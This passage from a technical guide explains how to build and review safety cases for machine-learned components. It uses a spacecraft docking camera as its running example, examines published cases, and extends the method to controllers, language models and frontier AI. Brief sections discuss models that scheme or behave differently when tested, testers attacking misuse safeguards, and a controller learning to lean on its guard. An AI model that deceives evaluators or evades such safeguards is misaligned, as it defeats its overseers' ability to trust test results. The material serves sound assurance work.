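5. The team exports the chosen network to ONNX, and ACETONE generates the C code. A script runs the same images through each version and compares the estimates.
6. The test program saves every estimate, and two independent scripts score them. StrictDoc shows the verdict with a link to the full report.
7. Marabou or α,β-CROWN checks a few precisely stated properties, and Copilot generates the simple monitors.
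8. gsn2x draws the safety argument, and a nightly job lists evidence that is out of date.

The team should freeze the version of every tool and every library the tools rely on, and archive them together. StrictDoc's maintainers stopped fixing the exact versions of its libraries because it took too much effort, so a fresh installation next year may behave differently. Koopman noted that attackers can reach a product through the outside software it depends on. An archive also protects against this, but only if somebody has checked the archived copies.

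A lot of work is still manual. People have to decide whether 4,000 glare images are enough, check samples of tags and labels, record every hand edit to the ONNX file, and judge whether rendered images match real ones closely enough. Someone also has to review each item that the nightly job flags. There will be many after a retraining, and a tired engineer may approve them without reading them. The team can reduce this risk by flagging only direct dependencies at first and having a second person repeat a few of the reviews.

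Commercial tools could replace several of these pieces. Their main advantage is that the vendor provides support and may supply a qualification kit. Some include the same software. BUGSENG embeds StrictDoc in its ECLAIR product, for example, so buying ECLAIR does not by itself provide a better requirements editor. A team with a qualification kit still needs to examine its own use of the tool. Ahmann advises reading the certificate and then asking for the full assessment report. Ahmann's example is Qt Safe Renderer, a display program whose certificate covers software development under the automotive standard but refers to tool qualification under the other standards.

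The docking team can compare products without relying on brochures by giving each vendor a small copy of the team's project, describing the knocked distance meter, and asking which images, networks and test results are affected. The team should also answer the same question using its own free toolchain, and record how long each answer takes.

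## Reviewing a finished safety case

The reviewer who must accept or reject the docking camera will receive a safety case that its developers have polished for months. A reviewer who reads it from the top claim down will mostly see the argument as the developers see it. It is better to start with the scope and operating conditions, look for hazards the developers left out, and only then check each inference and item of evidence. The next step is to examine the assumptions that nobody is responsible for and the plans for the years after release.

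Three published cases for vision components are good practice material, because their authors printed enough detail for an outsider to find faults.

- **SMIRK.** Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, describe an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a car simulator. They released its code, images and safety case openly. If the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects objects that don't resemble the training images, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone.
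- **Wildfire detection.** This is the nearest of the three to space practice. Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023), in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, wrote a case for a network on eight small satellites. It finds fires in images that include infrared bands, and the satellite sends a short text alert to the ground ahead of the much larger images. The network had not yet flown.
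- **Pedestrian crossings.** Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, derived requirements for a self-driving car that must stop at crossings. They covered data and training but stopped before verification and deployment.

The first two follow AMLAS, and the third uses the process that AMLAS grew out of.

### Scope and operating conditions

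The reviewer should check that the stated conditions match the intended use and that something keeps the system within them. SMIRK's conditions are deliberately minimal: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. These conditions are acceptable for a demonstrator, but the review of a real car could end at this check because no road meets them for long.

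The wildfire case originally included cities, but every urban test image failed, with many false detections. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the safety case should list cities as a limitation. They may have partly expected the failure, since they knew that some of their training labels might mark intense urban heat as fire. Narrowing the scope after a failed test is legitimate, but someone must then enforce the new limit. The satellites would pass over Portland on their way across Oregon, and the case doesn't describe how anyone would discard the alerts from there. Discarding them would also miss real fires at the city's edge, where many people live.

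### Hazards left out

A reviewer should write a list of hazards before reading the developer's list. Gauerhof and colleagues consider only the failure to stop for a pedestrian and explicitly exclude unnecessary stops. A car that stops unnecessarily can be hit from behind, so a full safety case would need to cover both hazards.

The SMIRK team considered both. It rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. The rating does not account for a driver who has come to rely on the system and is looking elsewhere.

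The docking camera's draft argument has a similar gap. It covers collisions caused by wrong distance estimates, but not damage caused by false alarms. A false alarm makes the spacecraft back away, which requires firing thrusters towards the satellite. If this happens often, the exhaust could damage the satellite's surfaces.

### Inferences

For each step, the reviewer supposes that everything below a claim is true and asks whether the claim could still be false.

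SMIRK must detect pedestrians with 93% accuracy within 80 m. Borg and colleagues took this figure from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that SMIRK could meet it. Meeting the target doesn't show that the system is safe enough, because nothing connects 93% accuracy to the number of people the car would hit.

The wildfire case allows 52 false alarms a month for Oregon alone, a limit Hawkins and colleagues set to match NASA's existing fire service. But that service produces about 52 a month for the whole United States.

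A reviewer can find some errors just by checking the arithmetic. Gauerhof and colleagues require detection at 50 m because, they say, a car travelling at 60 km/h and slowing by 20 km/h each second needs about that distance to stop. It would stop in 25 m, and would cover 50 m in the same three seconds only if it didn't brake at all. The mistake makes the requirement stricter, so it does no harm here, but a reviewer who finds one like it should recalculate the other numbers too.

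### Evidence

SMIRK's developers trained the network on three simulated people and kept three others for verification: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers from a company that had not worked on the network ran the final tests on 208,884 images. The anomaly detector made a large difference:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
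| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues report that the system met every requirement, but it did not meet the original version of the last one, which was that 99% of sequences must have no more than one miss. Their results table uses a limit of 3% instead, and they do not explain the change.

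The network meets the limit on false detections only with the anomaly detector, which also rejects real people. Adding the detector raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 m from 165 to about 2,900, and more than 90% of the additional misses were of the construction worker. The system never rechecks an object it has rejected, so one wrong rejection prevents it from braking for that person for the rest of the encounter. The error rate per image is therefore a poor measure of safety, and a reviewer should ask for the rate per encounter.

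The team then ran 25 scenarios in which the car would hit a pedestrian unless it braked. Two ended in collisions. The team judged the requirement met because it only requires the system to recognise the pedestrian, which it did each time. One of the collisions needs a better explanation. A pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car hit her at 15.99 m/s after starting at 16 m/s. Hard braking should have slowed the car by several metres per second in the second or so before impact. The team found no delay between the radar's warning and the braking, but that measurement would not show whether the warning itself was late.

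This was also the only scenario in which a pedestrian moved straight towards the car. The 25 scenarios can't cover every pair of test values, as they are supposed to, because six kinds of pedestrian and five directions already make 30 pairs.

The wildfire team planned to compare its integration results with NASA's detections, but the two sets of images came from different times. So the team judged the results by eye at three levels of strictness, which gave counts of 0, 27 and 96 false alarms. Hawkins and colleagues write that the strictest count "marginally missed" the limit of 52, but 96 is nearly twice that. The counts also seem to come from a single satellite pass, while the limit covers a month. At 27 false alarms a pass, the system would exceed its monthly limit on the second pass.

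A second problem is that the pixel sizes don't match. The training images have 30 m pixels, but the satellite's images would be 2,100 pixels wide and cover 32.5 km, or about 15 m a pixel. Unless somebody resamples the satellite's images, a fire would be about twice as many pixels wide in them as in the training images. The safety case requires representative resolution, but the published check of the data doesn't mention the mismatch.

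Gauerhof and colleagues are the most critical of their own evidence. They compared a public set of driving videos with their data requirements and found that it had no British crossings, fog or running pedestrians, and that most pedestrians were much closer than 50 m. The network's miss rate, averaged over a range of false-alarm settings, was 29% overall and 47% for pedestrians 50 to 75 pixels tall, who are probably the distant ones that are most important for the car to detect. They concluded that the dataset was not good enough. Their data requirements are also open to criticism, because five of them specify a "sufficient" range of something without defining "sufficient". The SMIRK team reused these requirements but deliberately removed the word.

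SMIRK's developers also learned that a simulator provides poor negative examples, because it contains only the objects people add to it. Their system never braked for a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid, but that is weak evidence of how it would respond to a deer. They also had to train colleagues to read the results, because a detection counts as false if the box around the pedestrian overlaps the true box too little, even though braking would be correct.

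### Assumptions without an owner

The crossing case assumes that the next component in the car ignores a detection that disappears for a single frame. If the people who build that component don't know about the assumption, they may change that behavior. In the docking camera's argument, the limit on persistent errors assumes that the guidance software never commands more than 5 cm a second. The reviewer should ask for the name of whoever is responsible for keeping each assumption true, then ask those people whether they know they are responsible.

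Liability concerns can make it difficult to establish who contributed what to a safety case. SMIRK's industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, so the project removed most records of individual contributions. That was a reasonable compromise for research software, but a customer should not accept it for a spacecraft.

### After release

A safety case describes one version of a system in the conditions its authors expected. Hawkins and colleagues plan to check the satellites' alerts on the ground against other fire data and update the software where necessary. They left for future work how such updates would affect the safety case.

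The reviewer can make acceptance depend on what happens in service. The docking network is allowed to make a dangerous error in at most 1 docking in 100. A network that just meets this limit has about a 10% chance of making at least one dangerous error in its first ten dockings, but only a 0.4% chance of making two or more. The two sides could agree in advance to investigate after the first error and stop docking after the second.

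### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Most of the objections above are defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types:

- A **rebutting** defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. SMIRK's 2.3% result rebuts the claim that it met a limit of 1%.
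- An **undermining** defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as the wildfire team's judging its results by eye.
- An **undercutting** defeater accepts the evidence but shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. SMIRK can ignore every cone and still brake for a deer.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter kind of safety case, makes a systematic search for defeaters part of the method. It also calls for deductive reasoning wherever possible, so that if the supporting claims are true, the conclusion must be true. Authors therefore write down the reason connecting them as a separate "side claim". For example, good results in simulation support a claim about orbit only with the side claim that the simulated conditions match those in orbit. A reviewer can then challenge the side claim directly, whereas an ordinary diagram might show only an arrow.

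According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), developers either refute a defeater with evidence or sustain it, in which case they must change the system or the argument. The case is incomplete until they have dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasoning, assumptions and potential impact for each defeater. This record matters most for dismissed defeaters, because a reviewer will want to check those.

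*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to machine learning. The safety consultancy Adelard wrote the templates for the UK defence laboratory Dstl. They cover requirements, hazard analysis, a sensor that uses machine learning, a monitor that checks it, and changes after release. Each has a table of defeaters and possible remedies, which a reviewer can use as a list of questions. For the sensor, the defeaters include trials that miss critical situations, simulations that aren't faithful enough, and performance measures that don't reflect safety.

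The tables also show where the field lacks answers. The only remedy they list for the difficulty of comparing and combining performance measures is further research. A developer who copies that row into a safety case has recorded the doubt without resolving it.

### One defeater in the docking camera's argument

Claim 4 in the docking camera's argument is that the rangefinder stops the approach in time when the network is dangerously wrong. Suppose the evidence is a test in which the rangefinder caught all 299 of the network's dangerous errors, the smallest number that can show a catch rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence.

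One defeater that Bloomfield and colleagues list for monitors applies here, which is that the sensor and its guard may perform poorly in the same situations. The reviewer rewrites it for this system as "glare that misleads the network may also blind the rangefinder". It is an undercutting defeater because all 299 results may be correct without supporting the claim.

The reviewer asks what caused each error. Deep shadow caused 280 of them and glare only 19. The rangefinder caught all 19 glare errors, but that shows only that it misses fewer than about 15% of such errors. If glare causes half of the network's dangerous errors in orbit, the overall miss rate could be about 7%, but the risk budget allows only 1%.

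The team now produces 299 dangerous errors in glare, and the rangefinder misses 12 of them, or 4%. Even if it caught every other error, its overall miss rate would be about 2%, twice the allowed rate. The team has to sustain the defeater and change something.

The team decides that the spacecraft will not approach when the Sun is within 30° of the camera's line of sight. Ordinary software can calculate that angle from the spacecraft's position and orientation, so the change also gives some support to Claim 5, that the spacecraft recognises unsuitable conditions. However, the spacecraft will have fewer opportunities to dock. The original test now contains only 280 relevant errors, so the team needs to test 19 more to demonstrate 99%.

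The new rule introduces a new defeater, because sunlight reflected from the satellite's panels can cause glare at other Sun angles. The team can test for this on the image rig or accept it as a residual doubt. If it accepts the doubt, someone with authority over the mission should sign for it.

### Putting a number on confidence

The 95% in that test is a statistical confidence, which assumes that the test conditions were right. Some researchers want to calculate confidence in the whole argument, accounting for doubts about the simulator, the labels and the hazard analysis.

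A small doubt about the argument can matter more than anything the tests measured, and leaving it out of the calculation treats it as zero. Suppose there is a 1% chance that everyone has overlooked a flaw that causes a collision in 1 docking in 10. That possibility alone contributes an expected collision rate of 1 in 1,000 dockings, which is ten times the limit of 1 in 10,000.

Confidence in a whole safety argument is hard to calculate because the reviewer's confidence in each claim is an opinion, and nobody has measured how the doubts about different claims are related. If an argument needs five claims and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the probability that all five are true is 77% if the doubts are independent. It could be as high as 95% if all the doubts come from one questionable simulator, or as low as 75% if at most one claim can be false.

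In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that any of the proposed methods gives trustworthy results, and they constructed examples where the methods gave implausible ones. Bloomfield and colleagues call the "calculus of confidence" a research topic and mostly settle for judging whether each doubt still matters. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence estimates to create an illusion of rigour.

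A reviewer can still use rough numbers privately to decide which doubt to investigate first. Writing "accept if confidence exceeds 90%" into a contract would be a mistake, because the developer could reach the threshold by revising its opinions.

### The case against safety cases

The best-known criticism of safety cases comes from Nancy Leveson, a system safety researcher at MIT. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that confirmation bias leads people who set out to show that a system is safe to notice the evidence that agrees with them and explain away the rest. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

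Defeaters are largely a response to this bias. They make the search for faults a formal part of the argument, and *Assurance 2.0* in particular treats that search as essential. But the bias can also affect which defeaters a team chooses, since it can fill a table with doubts it already knows how to answer. If a developer has refuted all 40 of its defeaters, the reviewer should suspect that nobody looked very hard. Outsiders with no stake in the result should write some of the defeaters.

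The Nimrod safety case is the standard example of what can go wrong. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. The danger had existed for decades, and the aircraft's recent safety case should have exposed it. Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared and approved the case assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, treated the work as paperwork, and left a large share of the hazards unresolved.

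Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, call them "risk cases", and have them written with the people who knew the aircraft. A competent safety case would probably have found the hazard, but that only partly defends the method, because deadlines, contractors and a reassuring history are normal, and a method that works only without them will often fail. The lesson for a reviewer is to look at the open items first and give no credit for past success that nobody has examined.

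A third criticism is that there is little evidence that safety cases improve safety. Britain introduced them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, but it reorganised the regulator and changed other rules at about the same time, so it is hard to know what the safety cases contributed. Accidents are also too rare for a quick comparison of companies with and without safety cases.

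The usual reply is that checklist standards have the same problem. Software developed under DO-178C and its predecessors has a very good record in airliners, but experienced engineers, cautious designs and thorough accident investigations must also have contributed, and nobody has separated their effects from those of the standards. DO-178C is also limited because it takes the system requirements as given. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight control software essentially did what its requirements specified. It pushed the nose down based on a single sensor, whose readings were wrong in both crashes.

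The good record is also weaker evidence about a network, because nobody can read its weights. An explicit argument is therefore more necessary for the docking camera, even though nobody has proved that such arguments prevent accidents.

One clear advantage of checklists is that two reviewers will usually agree on whether an item such as a test report exists. They may disagree about whether an argument is convincing, and a reviewer under pressure can be persuaded to accept a weak one. The docking camera's reviewer can reduce this risk by writing down, before opening the safety case, which findings would lead to rejection.

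## Applying the method to language models and other AI

The docking camera's reviewer can count the network's errors because every image has one right answer, the true distance. A component that fires thrusters or writes text often has no single right answer. Most of the method still works for learned controllers, but it works for a general-purpose language model only if the team narrows the model's job to something like an ordinary component's.

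### Learned controllers

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each one. Training adjusts the program's policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation, to maximize the total reward. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to controllers trained this way. Its example is a delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, without hitting an obstacle or staying too long in unsafe zones.

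One action is rarely right or wrong by itself, so the requirements apply to sequences of actions. Because the controller steers the whole vehicle, Imrie and colleagues give it the vehicle's safety requirements unchanged. These requirements need more careful wording. One limits time in an unsafe zone to 20 steps. The hazard analysis behind it counted the total over a mission, but the requirement doesn't specify a total, so a controller might comply by leaving after 19 steps and coming straight back. Another forbids hitting the obstacle "with probability of 0.1", which could permit a collision on one mission in ten or on nine in ten.

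The controller also has no fixed dataset, because its actions determine its next inputs. Recordings of past dockings, for example, could not fully test a new docking controller, because it would have steered differently and received different images. The data properties from AMLAS therefore apply mainly to the simulator, which must reproduce the real physics, cover the operating environment and supply the inputs that the real sensors would. The team writes a training plan and an internal test plan, and an independent team writes a verification plan.

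Some training methods build safety in as a constraint:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ limit

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ is the cost of breaking a safety rule, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes early rewards count more. E is the average over many missions, so a controller can satisfy the constraint and still break the safety requirement on some missions. Suppose the cost counts steps in unsafe zones and the limit is 20. A controller that spends 200 steps there on one mission in ten, and none on the others, averages 20 and satisfies the constraint, but it breaks the 20-step requirement on a tenth of its missions. The team therefore has to test the requirement directly, counting each mission as one trial.

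An independent guard still works, but training can change how often the spacecraft needs it. If the guard stops unsafe approaches during training without penalising the controller, the controller may learn to approach too fast and rely on the guard to intervene. A rangefinder-based guard that catches 99% of dangerous approaches is good enough if they occur in 1 docking in 100, but if they occur in half of all dockings, 1 docking in 200 ends in a collision. The team should penalise every intervention during training and also test the controller in simulation with the guard switched off.

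### Language models as components

Suppose the docking team wants a language model to read the spacecraft's fault messages during an approach and advise the operator whether to continue or abort. The team buys access to a general-purpose model that runs on the supplier's computers.

A developer can define a language model's operating conditions fairly well by allowing only messages that the flight software generates and only two answers. Covering those conditions with tests is much harder, because 300 kinds of message can form about 6 × 10²⁴ sequences of ten. The problem is much worse for a public chatbot, whose operating conditions include whatever anyone types. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on US defence principles, sets a top-level claim that holds only while the system operates within its defined scope. For a chatbot, that scope either excludes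 much of what people do with it or hardly limits anything.

The hazards differ too. The fault adviser can cause harm by giving wrong advice, which an ordinary hazard analysis would find. A general-purpose model can also cause harm by answering correctly, such as when someone asks how to make a weapon. An analysis that looks only for failures would miss this, so the team also has to ask who might misuse the model.

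For the adviser, experienced operators can label old fault logs with the right decision, and the requirement can limit how often the model misses an abort. Many other language tasks have no agreed answers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers then tend to compare the model with people or an older system that nobody certified. If operators miss 1 serious fault in 20, a model that is "no worse" may miss as many, and the comparison doesn't show whether that rate is acceptable.

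The method fails most completely on data traceability. The buyer usually can't inspect the training data, so it can't link a requirement to examples, correct a label or find out whether the test cases were in the training set. It can write new test cases, but running them on the supplier's service reveals them to the supplier. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of EASA's draft Concept Paper, the agency treats a precise description of the operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability and would accept off-the-shelf language models only under strict limits on criticality. Those limits seem necessary, because describing the conditions in which a model should work doesn't explain why it gave a particular answer.

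The supplier may also update the model without notice. A result of no failures in 299 test cases applies only to the version tested, so the team needs either a contract for a fixed version or its own copy of a model with published weights. With its own copy, the team can at least record a checksum and control changes.

A language model may also behave differently under test, unlike a fixed vision network, which gives the same estimate for the same image whether or not anyone is testing it. If the model responds to signs that a scenario is artificial, such as unusually tidy messages, even a million clean trials might reveal little about its behaviour in operation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, from over 10% to under 1%. That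 improvement is worth having, but both rates were measured in tests, so they are open to the same doubt. The docking team could run the adviser on real fault messages for several months without showing its advice to the operator, then compare that advice with the operator's decisions.

The independent check carries over best to language models. Ordinary software can abort the approach whenever certain fault codes appear, regardless of the model's output. The operator is a weaker check because, as EASA warns, people may trust an AI system too much.

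### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, face these problems but cannot choose a narrow task. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed that these developers write a safety case for each major decision, such as whether to release a model, and have an independent party review it. Many developers already had safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies on dangerous capabilities. A safety case would apply to one system, and would have to justify the framework and show that the developer had followed it.

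Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is a probability below 1 in 10 million a year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this from operation alone would take 30 million years without such an event. The sketch therefore argues that the model can't cause serious harm even if it tries, because it falls short of certain capability thresholds. This is called an inability argument. Experts set the thresholds, and evaluations and outside testers check that the model falls below them. The reasoning is sound in principle, but capability tests can't establish a probability as small as 1 in 10 million, and the argument no longer holds once a model reaches those thresholds.

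*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes what comes next. In that 2025 paper, a developer whose model has dangerous capabilities must argue that its protective measures prevent misuse. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through such a case for a hypothetical assistant:

1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests.
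2. Testers try to get the assistant to fulfil them, and the developer records how much time this takes. A separate test estimates how much time account bans would add.
3. The developer estimates how long would-be attackers are willing to spend and how likely they are to succeed in that time, without the assistant and with it.
4. The difference is the added risk. The developer releases the assistant only if this stays below a threshold, and keeps testing afterwards.

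In an invented example, a novice with six months has a 1% chance of success alone and a 5% chance with an assistant that has no safeguards. If the assistant has safeguards and evading them takes most of the six months, the chance might fall to 1.5%. The safeguards would then cut the risk the assistant adds from 4 percentage points to half a point. This calculation connects test results to harm, a connection missing from SMIRK's safety case for its 93% accuracy target.

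The case depends on the developer correcting problems within about a month, a period that Clymer and colleagues call arbitrary. That may be too slow if someone publishes a trick that defeats every safeguard. An attacker could collect the answers in an afternoon and would still have them after the developer restricted access. Clymer and colleagues require an upper bound on the risk if the safeguards suddenly stop working, but this bound may be the hardest number in the case to justify. The case also includes the claim that the model behaves in the evaluation as it would in deployment. The developer could support this claim by having some testers use ordinary user accounts, where the model has fewer signs that it is being tested.

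Lee and colleagues turned this kind of work into a general construction method in January 2026, after reviewing 112 studies. Anyone writing a safety case with their templates must state the conditions on each claim, say what kind of reasoning connects it to the evidence, and list the changes that require an update. The method also includes patterns for four recurring problems: capabilities that developers discover only after training, tasks without agreed answers, models that keep changing, and decisions based on thresholds. Using it would make a supplier's update harder to overlook. But as with AMLAS, the writer must still decide how much evidence is enough, and the paper's case study covers only one system, a government tool for evaluating tenders.

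Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York, think that much of this literature uses the term "safety case" without the engineering methods behind it. They object to its focus on the decision to deploy, since aircraft are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, not because they didn't crash in tests. In their own example, they start from two hazardous events, deception by the model and help with weapons of mass destruction, and argue for controls during development, deployment and later use. Their approach is an improvement, although only the developer can supply most of the evidence.

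Their treatment of risk is less convincing. They note that even a tiny chance of human extinction seems to make the severity infinite, and suggest using the British rule that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that rule, a developer may stop reducing a risk when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the harm is infinite, no cost is disproportionate, so somebody still has to choose a limit.

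Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that the UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. As of March 2026, however, frontier AI lacked the established regulations and standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. Developers publish system cards that describe a model's risks and test results, but a safety case also needs an argument that those results are good enough.

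### Warnings from critical-systems engineering

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, compare AI safety frameworks with the way engineers develop flight controls in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025). Flight-control engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, analyse the hazards, set safety requirements and check that these deal with every hazard. They specify the system only after these steps, then build and verify it and complete the assurance case.

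Specification and verification are already difficult for a vision network. A general-purpose model also undermines the five earlier steps, because its developer doesn't know where customers will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby consider failures in those steps more dangerous than failures in the later ones. They say that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from faulty verification, and that all the failures trace back to requirements that did not deal with a hazard.

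They warn that AI developers may be addressing the wrong risks by focusing on catastrophes and malicious users while ordinary mistakes multiply across a vast number of uses. They also consider the methods too weak. The company and national frameworks they examined relied on adversarial testing and on adjusting the model, and did not mention separate guards or several layers of defence. They argue that more of the same testing won't achieve failure rates low enough for critical systems.

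In a follow-up, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby advise engineers to build systems that use models safely instead of trying to make the models safe. This is good advice for the fault adviser, which ordinary software can override. It is harder to follow for a public chatbot, because recognising a dangerous answer usually takes another AI model. They accept such a checker if it differs from the model it checks and is demonstrably more reliable.

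The example case by Clymer and colleagues goes some way towards this. Separate classifiers screen requests and answers. Testers attack the classifiers and the model's own refusals together, so the developer needn't assume that the two fail independently. The failure rate is still many orders of magnitude above what an aircraft manufacturer would have to show. Bloomfield and Rushby also dismissed existential risk as a distraction, partly because they thought general intelligence was a long way off. Progress since October 2025 has made that forecast harder to defend, but the argument for external checks doesn't depend on it.

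### Language models as development tools

A language model can also be used on the ground to write flight code, tests or safety arguments. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA takes the position that such a tool may need no qualification if its users fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output for safety without verifying it this way, EASA says they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper doesn't define "fully" or "independently", and both words are hard to apply when one model writes the code and the tests.

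The docking rule is to abort when the distance is below 5 m and the closing speed is above 5 cm a second. Suppose the flight software stores the rate of change of distance, which is negative during an approach. A model mistakes this for closing speed and writes code that aborts when the stored value is above +5 cm a second. It makes the same mistake in the three tests that MC/DC requires, so all three pass with full coverage. In orbit, the spacecraft comes within 5 m at 8 cm a second, but the stored value is −8, so the software does not abort.

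For independent verification, someone who has seen neither the code nor the tests would work out the expected results from the requirement and the definition of the stored value. Using a second language model is cheaper but may not be independent enough. Suppose each model misreads 1 requirement in 50. If their mistakes were independent, both would misread about 1 in 2,500, so probably none of the project's 400. If half of the mistakes come from ambiguous wording that misleads both models in the same way, the check would miss about 4 of the 400.

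Full verification means checking every requirement, line of code and test. A model might write 10,000 lines in an hour, but a reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour needs 50 hours to check them. If the team also uses the model for the review, the team is relying on a review that nobody has verified.

| The model's job | What people must do to avoid qualifying it | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
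| Write flight code | Review all of it, and test it with their own tests | Reviewers skim code that looks tidy |
| Write tests for people's code | Check every expected result, and insert faults to see whether the tests find them | The tests confirm what the code does, not what it should do |
| Write both | Derive the expected results separately, then review the code and tests | An ambiguous requirement misleads everyone |
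| Approve code or trace links | Repeat the whole review | Nobody looks again at approved items |
| Draft a safety argument | Check each claim against its evidence, and list the hazards separately | A missing hazard leaves nothing to check |

Qualifying the model itself would be harder than any of this, because the same request can produce different code on different days and an update by the supplier could invalidate the work. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), a set of workshop slides, lists a draft standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. A team starting now should agree in writing with its customer on what counts as "full" and "independent".

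Models are easier to use safely for finding faults than for approving work. If a model suggests 30 reasons to doubt the safety case and 25 are nonsense, the team spends an afternoon sorting through them and still gets five useful questions. This use is dangerous only if someone treats an empty list as evidence that the case is sound.

The team should also record which model version wrote each function and in response to what request. If a tester later finds the sign error in the abort rule, the team can search for every other function where the same version used the rate of change of distance.
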